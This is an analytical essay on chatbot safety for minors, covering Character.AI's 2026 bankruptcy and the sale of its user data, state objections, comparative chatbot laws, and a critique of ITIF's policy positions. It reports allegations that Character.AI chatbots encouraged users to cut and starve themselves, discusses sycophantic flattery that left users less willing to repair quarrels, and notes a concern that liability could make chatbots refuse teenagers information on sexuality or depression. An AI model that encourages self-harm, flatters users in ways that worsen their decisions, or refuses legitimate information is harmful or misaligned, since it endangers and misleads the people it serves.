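Only the companies' internal plans could show what each lawsuit changed. If a product plan from July 2025 scheduled parental controls for late September, the Raines' lawsuit made little difference to the date. If the plan scheduled them for 2026 or left them out, the lawsuit probably mattered a great deal.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

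Kentucky's attorney general alleged in a new court filing in October 2026 that Character.AI's chatbots had sometimes encouraged users to harm or starve themselves. Horwitz (2026) reported the allegations on 8 October in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The company filed for bankruptcy four days later.

Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its bankruptcy filing on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) describes a sworn declaration in which he cited high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and potential investors' worries about litigation.

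Character.AI's own bankruptcy filings described a business that was unsustainable even without the lawsuits against it, Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's figures, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so even its best month would have fallen $4.2 million short of those two costs, before any legal fees.

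Many AI companies lose money, though, and survive because investors keep funding them. The lawsuits may have hurt the company more by frightening investors than by adding legal bills. Banning open-ended chat for minors presumably also drove away some users. The lawsuits probably hastened the company's end, but it was already in serious trouble.

### Who inherits the safeguards?

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would expect of any buyer. They had tried to agree terms with the company before it filed, but failed. Their nine conditions, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, included:

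- age assurance that doesn't rely only on the birth date a user types in
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- safeguards for users in crisis
- the removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers
- no training on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

Character.AI's restriction on minors was the most costly protection any chatbot company had adopted for teenagers. The states pointed out that it was voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They added that children could get round it and that it didn't cover a feature called Stories.

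Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's initial sale terms, a standard contract filed on 5 November, included none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general would not even count as seriously reducing the value of the business. A court order could still have added privacy terms, but the judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules.

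On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash for the app and its data. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The company wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. Harrison Dupré reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

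The states objected again on 20 November, and by the following week 42 attorneys general had joined the challenge. They said the data included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Jones explains that there is a precedent for targeting models. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data it had collected from children and any algorithms it had built with that data.

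Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology. Character.ai's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or any associated data. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so the terms could still change.

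Leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement on the original deal, and it came twelve days after the states' second objection. But the company can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If the states are right that it classed many children's accounts as adults', the buyer will receive some of those children's chats. The announcement also lists the company's AI models as part of the sale but doesn't specify whether they were trained on minors' conversations. If they were, deleting the chats would not remove what the models learned from them.

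The announcement says the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but it mentions no term that would require the buyer to keep the ban on open-ended chat. The buyer has just paid $24.7 million in cash for an unprofitable app, so it will have a strong financial reason to want more users.

### Did lawmakers act sooner this time?

A law can prevent a new owner from dropping a safeguard at will. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including by referring them to crisis services. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Companies must also take steps to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit pictures for minors. People harmed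 by a violation can sue.

OpenAI had introduced break reminders and crisis referrals before California's law took effect. The law therefore made some existing practices harder to withdraw and also required them of companies that had done nothing. New York had passed a narrower law on AI companions a few months earlier.

The next table compares how long each place took to pass a major law on social media's risks with how long it took to adopt rules that covered chatbots. The first count starts from Facebook's opening in February 2004, and the second from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

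| Place | Social media | Years after Facebook | Chatbots | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Age-Appropriate Design Code, September 2022 | 18.6 | SB 243, October 2025 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 19.7 | Same act, for some chatbots | 0.9 |
| European Union | Digital Services Act, October 2022 | 18.7 | AI Act, June 2024 | 1.5 |
| Australia | Minimum age of 16, November 2024 | 20.8 | Industry codes, September 2025 | 2.8 |

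Lawmakers were clearly quicker to act on chatbots than on social media, but the table makes the difference look larger than it was. Australia set up a children's online safety regulator in 2015, nine years before it passed its minimum age for social media. Companion chatbots are also older than ChatGPT, and California took about eight years to legislate on them, counting from Replika's launch in 2017.

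Some of the early rules fit chatbots badly because lawmakers wrote them for other products. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, as well as search engines and pornography. It applies to a site where people publish characters they have made, but a chatbot that only talks privately to one user could fall outside most of it. In February 2026, the government promised to close this gap. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could in principle cover a manipulative companion, but it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot that is merely too agreeable breaks the rule.

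Australia's codes are more specific. Since March 2026 they have required companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and material encouraging self-harm, using age checks where necessary. The country's minimum age for social media took effect in December 2025 but does not apply to ordinary chatbots.

The US Congress has been slower than California. The KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills with provisions on chatbots, passed the House of Representatives in June 2026. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by that August. Courts can also block laws after they pass, as a federal judge did with California's design code in 2023 on First Amendment grounds. Chatbot companies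 will probably raise similar objections.

### Is fear of lawsuits a kind of learning?

If a chatbot company had seen families sue Instagram and protected teenagers before anyone sued a chatbot maker, it would have learned from social media, even if it only wanted to avoid paying damages. Under Levitt and March's definition, an organization learns when it turns conclusions about the past into routines, so a legal department's checklist would count.

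The dates suggest that lawsuits against social platforms had little influence on chatbot companies at first. Families and school districts were suing the platforms in large numbers by 2022, and a coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023. Yet Character.AI didn't separate teenagers from adults until families had sued it, and OpenAI released parental controls only after it was sued too. Until 2026, chatbot companies could also reason that the social media cases might fail.

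That became harder after the Los Angeles verdict in March 2026 and Meta's settlement in August. Investors who worried about litigation at Character.AI may have learned this lesson better than the company, because they could put their money elsewhere. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens between the verdict and the settlement, but it was also facing its own lawsuits, so we can't tell from the timing how much the verdict and those lawsuits each influenced the launch.

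Companies that mainly fear lawsuits will also tend to concentrate on the harms that are easiest to prove in court. Lawyers can most easily build a case around an identifiable victim and a saved conversation, which makes suicide and sexual exploitation serious legal risks for a company. Loneliness that worsens gradually over two years is far harder to prove. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens fit this prediction reasonably well, since hotline referrals were far more reliable for suicide and self-harm than for depression. This evidence is suggestive at best, though, because suicidal messages may simply be easier to detect than signs of depression.

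### Are lawmakers copying the wrong remedies?

ITIF accepts that chatbots need regulation, but argues that lawmakers are reusing remedies that have already failed on social media. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, government time limits and warning labels. It argues that age checks make adults give up privacy, that children get round bans, and that a ban could cut off teenagers who have nobody else to talk to at night. ITIF cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice.

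ITIF would prefer a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a phone or computer. Apps would check for the flag and block restricted content, so nobody would have to send an identity document to each chatbot company. ITIF also supports better parental controls, teaching children how chatbots work, and crisis referrals like those required by SB 243.

The child flag is a good idea for families who use it. But like ChatGPT's parental controls, it does nothing for a teenager whose parents never switch it on. Children can also get around it by borrowing somebody else's device, so if evasion is a reason to reject age checks, it counts against the flag too. Age checks that run automatically at least reach some of the children whose parents aren't paying attention.

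ITIF is more persuasive about the burden those checks place on adults. It quotes an accuracy rate of 99.3% on users aged 13 to 17 for Yoti, the company OpenAI hired in Italy. Yoti's published figure of that size is the share of those teenagers its software estimates to be under 25, rather than under 18. A chatbot company that used a cut-off of 25 would catch nearly all of them, but many adults in their early twenties would have to prove their age another way.

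Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, doubts that time limits suit a tool teenagers use for schoolwork. A two-hour limit like the one in Meta's settlement could cut off a pupil who has spent the afternoon revising chemistry but wouldn't affect one who spends 90 minutes every night with a chatbot boyfriend. Time spent was already a crude measure of harm on Instagram, and it is cruder for chatbots because a teenager can use the same one as a tutor and a companion.

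Lawmakers can answer much of this by limiting particular uses instead of the whole product. Character.AI's temporary cap, for example, applied only to teenagers' open-ended chats. California requires only reminders, and only on companion chatbots, though ITIF opposes making even these compulsory. A general limit might also interrupt less homework than Kreps fears, because most teenagers would rarely reach two hours, going by OpenAI's figures on their daily use. Those who did would include the pupils revising hardest and some of the teenagers most in need of a break.

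ITIF also objects to proposed bans on sycophancy, because the term is vague and users prefer agreeable chatbots. Vagueness is a serious problem for a law, since a court would have to distinguish flattery from politeness. Users' preference is a much weaker argument, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated flattery highly even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

The deepest disagreement is over how much to leave to companies. ITIF wants them to develop shared standards and warns that a broad legal duty to prevent harm would lead to expensive lawsuits and excessive blocking. A chatbot might then refuse to give a teenager information about sexuality or depression. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on legislators to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments.

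Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens the case for binding rules, because even a sincere voluntary safeguard may not outlast the company that adopted it, but it doesn't settle how broad those rules should be. A legal requirement to keep minors out of romantic role-play, or to refer suicidal users to help, would bind the next owner without requiring a judge to decide how much flattery is excessive.
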